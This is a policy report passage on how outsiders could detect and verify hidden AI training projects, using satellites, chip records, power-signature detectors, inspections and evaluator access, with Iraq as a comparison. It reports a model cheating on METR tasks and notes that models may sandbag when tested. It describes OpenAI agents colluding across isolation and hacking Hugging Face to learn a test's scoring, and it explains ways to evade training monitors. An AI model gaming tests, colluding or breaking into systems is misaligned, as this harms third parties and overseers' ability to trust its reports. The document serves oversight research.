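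The closest thing to a published detection rate comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all those below. But nobody was trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding the larger one would be difficult. They add that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

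A state could also keep a large site off the public grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. They warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish an underground data centre from any other tunnel.

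Power use can also raise false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 megawatts, and note that smelters and chemical plants also draw heavy, steady power. The satellite company SatVu says its thermal images show which cooling systems and substations at a site are working. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that SatVu demonstrated this on a cryptocurrency mine. Heat is therefore good evidence that machines are running, but it doesn't show whether they are running AI.

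People may be a better source. A large site needs builders, engineers and suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that suppliers of other specialised equipment could reveal a hidden site even if the chip sellers did not. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, searches of financial records for chip rentals and hiring, and sting operations. It cites Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence as a precedent for using spies and intercepts. That review covers the successful exposure of Khan's nuclear smuggling network, but also the human sources on Iraq whose reports proved unreliable. An engineer who leaves an AI company may be frightened, resentful or hoping for asylum, and may have seen only part of the work, so a single account should carry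 little weight until someone corroborates it.

### Counting the chips

Outsiders know far more about who owns advanced AI chips than about where the chips are. Very few companies make them, so sales records show who bought most of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The data centres it has mapped hold only 15 per cent of the total.

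The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips under a joint agreement, even if a government hid as many as it could, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote that summary, also contributed some of the plan's text. The agreement would let each side inspect the other's data centres and chip factories, so a government that could only spy on its rival should expect to find fewer chips.

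The share of chips that governments can locate also differs from their chance of discovering a hidden project. If they found 98.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would still be missing, and one owner might hold many of them. The forecasters calculate that a hidden project with so small a share of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate would be much less reassuring to someone who expects better algorithms to matter more than chips.

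Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's computing power. Indictments and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the higher estimates allow for undetected smuggling.

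Chinese firms have also used a gap in the export rules to obtain chips through their foreign subsidiaries. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a harder line on China, says nobody is sure how many chips this involved.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question in its title unanswered and tries two methods. One counts the chips China could have acquired by every route, and the other infers how many it needs to train and run its known models. Using both is a sensible check because they fail for different reasons. The count can miss smuggled chips, and the inference can be wrong if developers have found more efficient ways to train or run their models.

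### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

That problem arose in the winter of 2024–25, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said that the final training run for its V3 model had used 2,048 H800 chips, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. It put the cost at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Others gave much higher figures for its chips.

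| Source | Date | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s for V3's final training run |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | January 2025 | About 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred from China |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research company | January 2025 | Access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including roughly 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s |
| An unnamed US official, quoted by Reuters | June 2025 | "Large volumes" of H100s |
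| Nvidia | June 2025 | Lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s |

Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM, may have been repeating an earlier remark by the founder of SemiAnalysis, who had mentioned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation without saying they were all H100s. A US House committee report that April also drew on SemiAnalysis's figures. If so, several of the apparently separate estimates came from one company, which did not publish enough evidence for others to check them.

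Some of the claims are compatible, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one training run. Outsiders could test DeepSeek's account of that run because the company had published the model and described its training. By a standard estimate, training takes six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a fragment of text). V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours, so each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second. That is a third of the H800's maximum at ordinary precision, which is normal for a large training run, so DeepSeek's account is credible.

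Nobody could run a similar check on how many chips DeepSeek owned. In September 2025 the company disclosed that it also had some A100s, an older chip, and had used them in early experiments. In December the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled newer-generation chips, and Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation. After a year of intense attention, outsiders still disagreed about the hardware of a company that publishes its models, and a secret government project would give them much less evidence.

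The dispute was also partly about lawbreaking rather than danger. Whether someone violated US export rules depends largely on whether DeepSeek had H100s or H800s, but anyone could assess the released models without knowing which chips trained them.

### Seeing what the systems can do

Anyone can test a released model, and several leading Chinese companies release models, but a hostile government would most fear the systems that have not been released. Satellites cannot photograph a better training algorithm, which may be a few pages of code. In an article for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much as chips and data centres. He cites reports that DeepSeek's success surprised senior American officials.

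Better algorithms also make the visible evidence less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system, while new training methods let developers spread the work over several smaller sites. A search for buildings that use more than 10 megawatts could therefore become less informative each year, even if the satellites stay just as good.

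The automation of research may be the hardest thing for outsiders to detect, because a company could replace human researchers with AI systems in the same building, using the same chips and power supply. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much they use it. Outsiders might notice that a company was producing more research without hiring more people, but better tools for its human staff would have the same effect.

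To find out directly, a government would need someone inside the company or access to its network. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes weak security at American sites, including a case in which attackers stole intellectual property. An intruder who can read internal test results and messages has better evidence than any satellite can provide, but usually cannot publish it without losing access, so other governments would have to trust secret intelligence, as they did in 2003.

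A company that discovers an intruder may also be unable to tell whether the intruder is monitoring its work, stealing it or preparing to sabotage it. Arnold notes that a spy who monitors a rival's progress could use the same access to copy the rival's secrets and overtake it. According to the report that TIME describes, an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more.

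Even stolen documents may contain only guesses. MIRI points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at particular tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Developers can also improve a finished model considerably by training it further and giving it tools. An internal memo in which staff predict a breakthrough is evidence of what they expect, and they may be wrong.

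### Reading intentions

Outsiders can learn some intentions from public statements. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most of the leading AI companies plan to automate their own research, and they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on the advantage this could bring. Such a plan is evidence that a company may cross MAIM's red line, but it is weak evidence that anyone means to dominate other countries, because companies that want to sell products or cure diseases announce the same plan.

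A government could take over a private AI project after it succeeds, so the intentions that matter most may be those of government leaders, who may not yet have considered what they would do with it. In Iraq, analysts could study one ruler's decades of violent behaviour. For an AI project, they would have to predict the choices of executives and officials, some of whom may have left their jobs by the time a decision comes.

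### Are MAIM's targets visible enough?

MAIM depends on governments noticing when a rival is about to cross a line. MIRI lists seven conditions that any such threat must meet:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Other states can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They are able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes they are willing to.
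6. The threatened loss is greater than what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI thinks MAIM's main weakness is the lack of a clear line that outsiders can monitor. It also considers the proposal circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. States could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but MIRI compares that to blackmail and expects the target to resist.

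Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast AI development with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable and each side can see it in time to respond. AI developers could hide a data centre or divide the work among several. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a foreign government could judge how dangerous the systems were even if the developers worked openly.

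In Arnold's example of such a mistake, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. He thinks monitoring would be harder for the United States than for China, because American laboratories have poor security while Chinese companies work under a state with strong counterintelligence. American analysts would also have to watch for deception, since a country that feared sabotage would have good reason to understate its progress.

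Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for the risk of mistaken attacks. They reply that today's data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that fully automated research would take long enough for rivals to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has yet used one to shut down the US power grid.

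A state could probably find a rival's data centres to attack because they are so large, but that doesn't mean it would know when an attack was justified. The comparison with the power grid is limited in a similar way, because a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, leaving doubt only about how the United States would respond. Automated research might begin without any visible event, so a vague red line would add to existing doubt about what the rival was doing. Vague threats may still discourage a reckless project, but they do little to protect a harmless one from a nervous rival.

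Outsiders could therefore probably find large concentrations of chips, as MAIM's defenders argue, but would probably struggle to detect automated research, as the critics argue. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this difference, because they want agreed inspections to supplement spying and say that transparency would let states enforce earlier red lines.

### When testers have full access

Access to a system does not always settle what it can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the testers scored attempts in which the model cheated.

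The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest, even though METR ran the tests itself. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, because the model did not do the task as set. But it may underestimate a model that could have succeeded honestly, and a model that breaks rules to reach its goal may be more worrying for that reason alone. METR said that the figures were not robust. A developer who wanted to reassure people could cite a real measurement of about a day and a half of human work, the lowest figure, while a hostile government could cite one of nearly seven working weeks, the highest.

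In August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. It took these precautions without waiting for proof of danger, and on 1 September it classified the model as critical. The Security Council had similarly put the burden of proof on Iraq by requiring it to show that its weapons were gone.

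A company that takes on this burden itself bears most of the losses, can run more tests, and can resume work when it has an answer. If a government imposes the burden on a rival, someone else bears the losses, and neither side may be able to resolve the doubt. The company and the government also have opposite incentives. Caution loses the company money, so its admission that it cannot rule out danger is somewhat credible, although it can also use a warning to advertise how powerful its model is. The government may benefit from delaying its rival, and it can truthfully say that it "cannot rule out" danger from almost any foreign project it cannot inspect.

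A foreign government that wanted to attack could use OpenAI's admission as evidence. If companies expected that, they would have a reason to test less or keep the results secret. Iraq's leaders faced a similar problem, because each disclosure about old weapons gave other governments another reason to distrust them. Anyone who wants honest reporting from AI companies therefore has to make sure that a company's warning does not automatically justify sabotage.

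### Where Iraq is a poor guide

The Iraq Survey Group could settle most of the question of whether Iraq had chemical weapons in 2003 once it could search the country. Investigators who captured an entire AI project might establish what its staff had built but still disagree about whether it would have caused a disaster, because that depends partly on a forecast of how the system would behave and how much power it would give its owner. After a successful strike, no one could test that forecast, because the project would have been stopped before it finished.

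Wildeford and Delaney question whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. They argue that progress may be gradual enough for rivals to keep up, spies may steal the leading models, and nuclear forces may survive well enough to deter an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage. Because of this disagreement, even members of the post-war commission that Buchanan and Keohane propose might agree on every fact about the project and still disagree about whether the attackers had been right.

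AI projects also change much faster than Iraq's weapons programmes did. American agencies took four years to notice that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons work. In that time, an AI project might replace its models several times, so an accusation that was correct in January could be wrong by summer. An inspection that found nothing dangerous would go out of date just as quickly, because developers can make a system more dangerous without buying new chips.

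In other ways outsiders start with more information than they had about Iraq. Most advanced AI work takes place in companies that sell products, publish some of their research and employ people who change jobs. A few manufacturers supply the chips, and large data centres are visible in satellite images. Analysts in 2002 had little comparable evidence, and some of their evidence was four years old. But they knew what a chemical weapon was and what it could do, and it is less clear what a dangerous AI system would be or could do.

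## How could an independent body check such a project?

Inspectors inside a suspected AI project could learn far more than satellites can show, because they could count the chips, read the records, question the staff and test the models. No international body has yet run such an inquiry, so the following case is imaginary. Two countries have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, and one accuses a company in the other of secretly training a larger one. The company says its data centres only run finished models for customers (inference). Its government lets in inspectors whom neither country controls.

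The inspectors would check whether the company broke a limit on training size, which is simpler than judging whether its AI is dangerous. MIRI's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, uses such limits as a substitute because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to judge a developer's whole case that its system is safe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

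Some steps of the inquiry are much closer to ready than others. The times in the table are rough estimates for a cooperative company.

| Step | What it could settle | Likely time | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of chips and sites | What the company claims to have | Weeks | Yes |
| Comparison with sales and power records | Whether the claims add up | Weeks to months | Mostly |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are where the company says | Days per site | Yes |
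| Checks on computing | Whether the declared sites ran only the declared work | Up to a day for current work, months for past work | Mostly research |
| Interviews | Whether staff accounts agree with each other and the records | Weeks | Yes, with uncertain results |
| Model tests | What the models handed over can do | Weeks to months | Partly |

### Declaring and counting the chips

The company would first list its data centres, the serial numbers of its chips and the main jobs they have run. The Security Council gave Iraq 30 days for its declaration in 2002, and a company with good records could probably meet the same deadline. A declaration commits the company to details that inspectors can check, though it proves little by itself.

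Suppose the company declares 50,000 H100 chips, but sales records show that it bought 56,000. The other 6,000 could be at a secret site, or the company may have resold them, scrapped them or left them in a warehouse. Inspectors could ask to see the receipts or the chips. They could also compare electricity bills with the declaration. By the MIRI survey's figures, 50,000 H100s draw about 65 megawatts, so a company that used 80 megawatts would have to explain the difference.

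This comparison would miss smuggled chips that were never in accurate sales records, and a site with its own generator might have no electricity bill. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones. Inspectors would still rely on informants, satellites and intelligence agencies for that search. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes such methods, which need little or no access, from methods that the suspected country must approve. The remaining steps all need its approval.

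### Inspecting the sites

Inspectors would arrive at short notice, because with enough warning the company could move equipment. They would compare the chips' serial numbers with the declaration, but would not have to check every chip. If 1 per cent of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. The sample could not reveal chips that the company never declared, so the inspectors would also look for undeclared rooms, cables and cooling equipment.

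*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of how ready these methods are, rates physical inspection as deployable now. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey also describes the most demanding level of audit that researchers have proposed, which would add destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. Those researchers say it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

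### What have the computers been running?

Even if every declared chip is in place, the project may have used some for forbidden training. Inspectors would want to know what the chips are doing now and what they did before the accusation.

A data centre's electricity use gives some evidence of whether it is training an AI model. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this cycle, whereas inference has no such regular pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a program that follows the cycle even when its timing drifts. In simulations, the program identified at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needed only a power meter that took two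 readings a second.

Of the eight ways of hiding the training that were tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the program. The strongest version escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the program still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale training, hiding also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

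At those rates, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 870, enough to raise a 1 per cent suspicion to 90 per cent. Real alarms would be weaker evidence because the program detects training only by its regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it. Kimpson and colleagues also did not test it on a real data centre. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, daily checks of 100 innocent data centres would produce about 36 false alarms a year. An alarm would be a good reason to send inspectors, but not enough to establish a violation.

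A sensor on each chip can pick up more detail. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped one to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden training, and one caught only 43 per cent of a disguised kind absent from those examples. Kimpson's detector instead learned from examples of permitted work and flagged everything else. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among customer work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

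The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chip. If they leave out one kind of permitted work, the detector may raise constant alarms, and they will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly runs training during the recording, the detector may treat that training as normal and raise no alarm. In one of Kimpson's tests, contaminating about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one form of training. Testing the detector with known training does not expose every such failure, so inspectors would probably need to control the chip while recording. The experiment also used a small model, and Kimpson did not test whether an operator could defeat the detector by adjusting how the training is disguised.

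Newly installed sensors cannot show what the chips did earlier. To check past work, inspectors could start by adding up the chip-hours used by the declared jobs and comparing the total with what the chips could have provided. In a 30-day month, 50,000 chips can provide 36 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 30 million, the remaining 6 million would be more than twice what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. The chips may have been idle for those hours, which old power records could help confirm. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared jobs on a computer they trust and compare the results.

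The company might have altered its records before handing them over. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a system to prevent this, which works as follows:

1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data.
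2. The inspectors store the hashes and the company keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the company sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Computers there check that the data matches the hashes and that the work was permitted.

If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, checking 3,200 of them would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The system would make it hard to send the results of secret training out of the data centre over the monitored cables, but it would not directly stop the training. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying a model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

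Some trials of verification methods have begun. The hardware company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that uses network taps and repeated computations on a rack of H200s. It also reports that the startup Lucid Computing runs a site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Because Amodo has an interest in promoting this work, the published failures will be better evidence of how well the methods work than Amodo's optimistic claims.

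### Interviewing the staff

Interviews need no new technology, so inspectors could begin them on the first day. Engineers could explain gaps in the records, and contradictions between their accounts would show inspectors where to look next. A whistleblower could lead inspectors to an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes both methods as relatively simple and backed by precedent, but calls their effectiveness unclear. It depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

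A large training run involves many people, but managers could tell most of them that it was for a permitted purpose. Employees of a state-backed project might also fear punishment for speaking honestly, as Iraqi scientists did, in which case their agreement with the official account would be only weak evidence that it is true. An inspection body would have to offer private interviews and be able to protect witnesses and their families, possibly abroad.

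### Testing the models

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a reassuring result does not show that the company handed over its most capable model. A model may also underperform or behave differently when it recognises a test. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing group Apollo Research, argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Inspectors would therefore want earlier versions of each model and its training records, as well as the finished product.

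Some companies already agree to give outside testers some of this access. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, the model's unedited reasoning, and a version that OpenAI called "railfree". But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Even with this access, METR did not get a robust measure of the model's abilities.

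### Protecting secrets during an inspection

An inspector who can read a company's code could also steal it, and a military project would have even more to lose. American intelligence infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s, so a government that feared spying could cite a precedent.

Computers can reduce the risk by running a check and releasing only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected the testing code together and ran it on private data from several organisations, without revealing the data to each other. Such demonstrations can use confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it.

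Harack thinks existing tools are probably good enough for checking commercial models. He warns that they were not designed to resist a determined attack by the United States or China, so they may not protect state secrets. For such secrets, he and his colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. The company would submit its original data there, hashes would show that it had not altered the data, and only the test results would leave. The inspectors could keep their tests secret, which would make it harder for the company to train a model just to pass them.

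Harack and colleagues think governments could build the devices outside the chips within months, whereas new security features inside AI chips would take years to spread. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from military sites so that inspectors don't have to go near other secrets. Governments would still have to decide whether people could examine an unclear result. Reporting only a pass or fail protects more secrets, but a government that already distrusts the company may not believe it.

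### What access exists today?

The European Commission has the strongest legal power to test AI models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for the source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. These powers cover American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, but the Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Illinois also has an audit law for AI companies, but it can enforce that law only against companies its courts can reach.

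American companies have voluntarily promised more intrusive access. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving such access and would publish its risk assessments.

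Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, may not be independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free access to the models.

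OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers.
- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward, and plans to test the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour.
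- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects assessors' access to increase.

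*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms governing what Apollo can publish. Under these terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, a protection that readers of the CIA's 2002 white paper on Iraq did not have.

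### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then investigated from outside OpenAI.

METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Unlike the counts, which are on record, this conclusion is an interpretation of what the agents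 wrote and did.

Findings this detailed required OpenAI's internal records. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but not how hundreds of agents had coordinated inside another company. An OpenAI safety researcher, Tomek Korbak, also served as the investigators' technical contact. OpenAI later fired him and two other safety employees, according to Boise State Public Radio. An inquiry that depends on help from a company's staff can lose that help when they leave.

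The case was also easier than a search for secret training. The investigators knew that an attack had happened and roughly when, and OpenAI had already accepted that its agents were probably responsible. Inspectors looking for a hidden training run might have no known event to start from, and the company would have a reason to deny it.

### Who could order an inspection?

All this access depends on a company's consent or on domestic law. The AI companies' White House accord of September 2026 commits them to outside auditors, but it is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. A court can force a company to produce documents, but American and Chinese courts cannot do that to each other's military laboratories. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their help, but only models they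 had released.

On 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November. If runaway agents from one country attacked the other, the channel could help both governments avoid mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. But a government that asked a question through it would receive only the other side's account and would have no right to check it.

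The inspectors in Iraq had a Security Council mandate that required Iraq to let them into any site. No international body has comparable authority over AI projects. The Council could create one, but the United States and China lead in AI and can each veto any resolution, so inspections would be far easier to impose on weaker countries. A treaty could cover both powers if they agreed to it before any accusation arose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could make refusing inspection a violation in itself. Other countries could then respond to the refusal without claiming that it proved secret training.

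## What should have to be shown before an AI project is coerced?

Even if a treaty gave inspectors a right of entry, governments would still need to decide how much evidence justifies each kind of coercion. The seven requirements below combine partial answers from courts, philosophers and intelligence reformers. The selection is this report's own, as is the idea of applying the requirements more strictly to more harmful measures. No government or court has adopted the set.

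1. The accuser says what the project is doing, where and since when, precisely enough that evidence could prove the claim false.
2. Analysts trace every report to its origin, count each source once, and have someone other than the source's handlers vet it.
3. The accuser discloses its confidence levels and its own specialists' dissents to everyone who must approve the measure, and to the public when it acts.
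4. The accused learns the claim and the reasons for it, and has a fixed time to answer.
5. A body that neither side controls checks the claim with its own access to the facts.
6. Inquiries have deadlines, and every coercive measure lapses on a set date unless its supporters justify it again with current evidence.
7. A later review compares the claim with what turned out to be true, and an accuser that was wrong pays for the damage.

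### Would the requirements have prevented the Iraq war?

| Requirement | What went wrong over Iraq | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | Officials could explain any empty site by saying that Iraq had hidden the weapons | Large for the nuclear charge, small for the others |
| Sources vetted and counted once | The claim about mobile laboratories rested mainly on Curveball | That claim would have failed, but analysts had other reasons to believe in the weapons |
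| Dissents and confidence published | The white paper concealed who disagreed and how unsure the agencies were | Some lost votes, probably too few |
| Chance to answer | Iraq's representative had seven minutes to reply to Powell | Small, because few governments trusted Iraq's answers |
| Independent check | Inspectors were at work, but nobody had to wait for them | The largest, if governments had been obliged to wait |
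| Time limit | Congress's authorisation had no expiry date | Uncertain |
| Review with consequences | Several inquiries found serious errors, but no government paid a penalty | Small, because most officials believed their own claims |

The independent check had the best chance of changing the outcome. The nuclear charge would probably have collapsed if the invading governments had stated exactly what they believed about the tubes, magnets and uranium, and a rule had made them wait until about mid-June 2003 for the IAEA's conclusion. The questions about anthrax and VX might have stayed open however long they waited.

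Publishing the dissents would probably not have defeated the war resolution by itself, since 28 of the senators who supported it would have had to change sides.

An expiry date on the authorisation might have achieved more. The agencies never reissued their October estimate to reflect the inspections. If the authorisation had lapsed after 90 days, Congress would have had to vote again by 9 January 2003, six weeks after inspections resumed. That same day, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the aluminium tubes seemed consistent with rockets. Many members might still have voted for war, but they would have had to address his findings.

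Together, the seven requirements would probably have eliminated the claims about a nuclear program and mobile laboratories. Most officials would still have believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A president who wanted the war for other reasons could have fought it on that basis, though with less support at home and abroad.

### Applying them to a hidden training run

Suppose two countries have agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, and one suspects a company in the other of a hidden run. A specific accusation would be that since 1 March the company has used about 50,000 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site for a run of 10²⁶ operations. At realistic speeds, the run would take roughly three to eight weeks and draw about 65 megawatts. The accusation would be false if the site drew only 10 megawatts or if its chips arrived in June. Accusing the company of "racing to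 superintelligence" would be too vague to test this way.

The government's analysts start with a 10 per cent suspicion that the run exists. Satellite pictures then show a building with enough cooling for the run, which they consider three times as likely if the run exists as if it does not, so the suspicion rises to 25 per cent. An engineer who has left the company describes the training, and they judge this account four times as likely if the run exists, which raises the suspicion to 57 per cent. Two more reports arrive, one from an allied agency and one from an exile group, but both repeat what the same engineer said. If the analysts treated each report as independent and as strong as the engineer's first account, the suspicion would reach 96 per cent, but if they count the engineer only once, it stays at 57 per cent.

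The next table shows the evidence that would suffice for each measure. The percentages are judgements about how much harm a mistake would do. The threshold formula would give a different number for each forecast of the disaster, so governments should set the standards before they have a suspect.

| Measure | Evidence | Procedure | Lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | A suspicion of 10 per cent, with one vetted source or unexplained measurement | Private request, with an answer due in five days | 30 days |
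| Export controls on the company | About 33 per cent, from two separate kinds of evidence | Legislators and allies see the dissents; the company can answer afterwards | 90 days |
| Sanctions on the company | More likely than not, after the company has answered | The company receives the reasons; a court or panel sees the secret evidence | 180 days |
| Cyber sabotage | About 75 per cent that the run exists, plus separate evidence that it is dangerous | Inspectors have gone in or the company has refused them; someone outside the executive approves; a review follows within a year | One operation |
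| Military strike | About 95 per cent that the run exists, plus strong evidence from the system itself that disaster is close | Independent experts confirm the facts; milder measures have failed or would come too late; the strike is lawful; the attacker sets aside money for compensation | One operation |

At 57 per cent, the government could demand information and block chip shipments to the company. It could impose sanctions once it had heard the company's answer, but it could not attack.

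If the company refuses to admit inspectors, that alone should not raise suspicion much. With the likelihood ratio of 1.5 used earlier for Iraq's refusals, suspicion rises only to 67 per cent.

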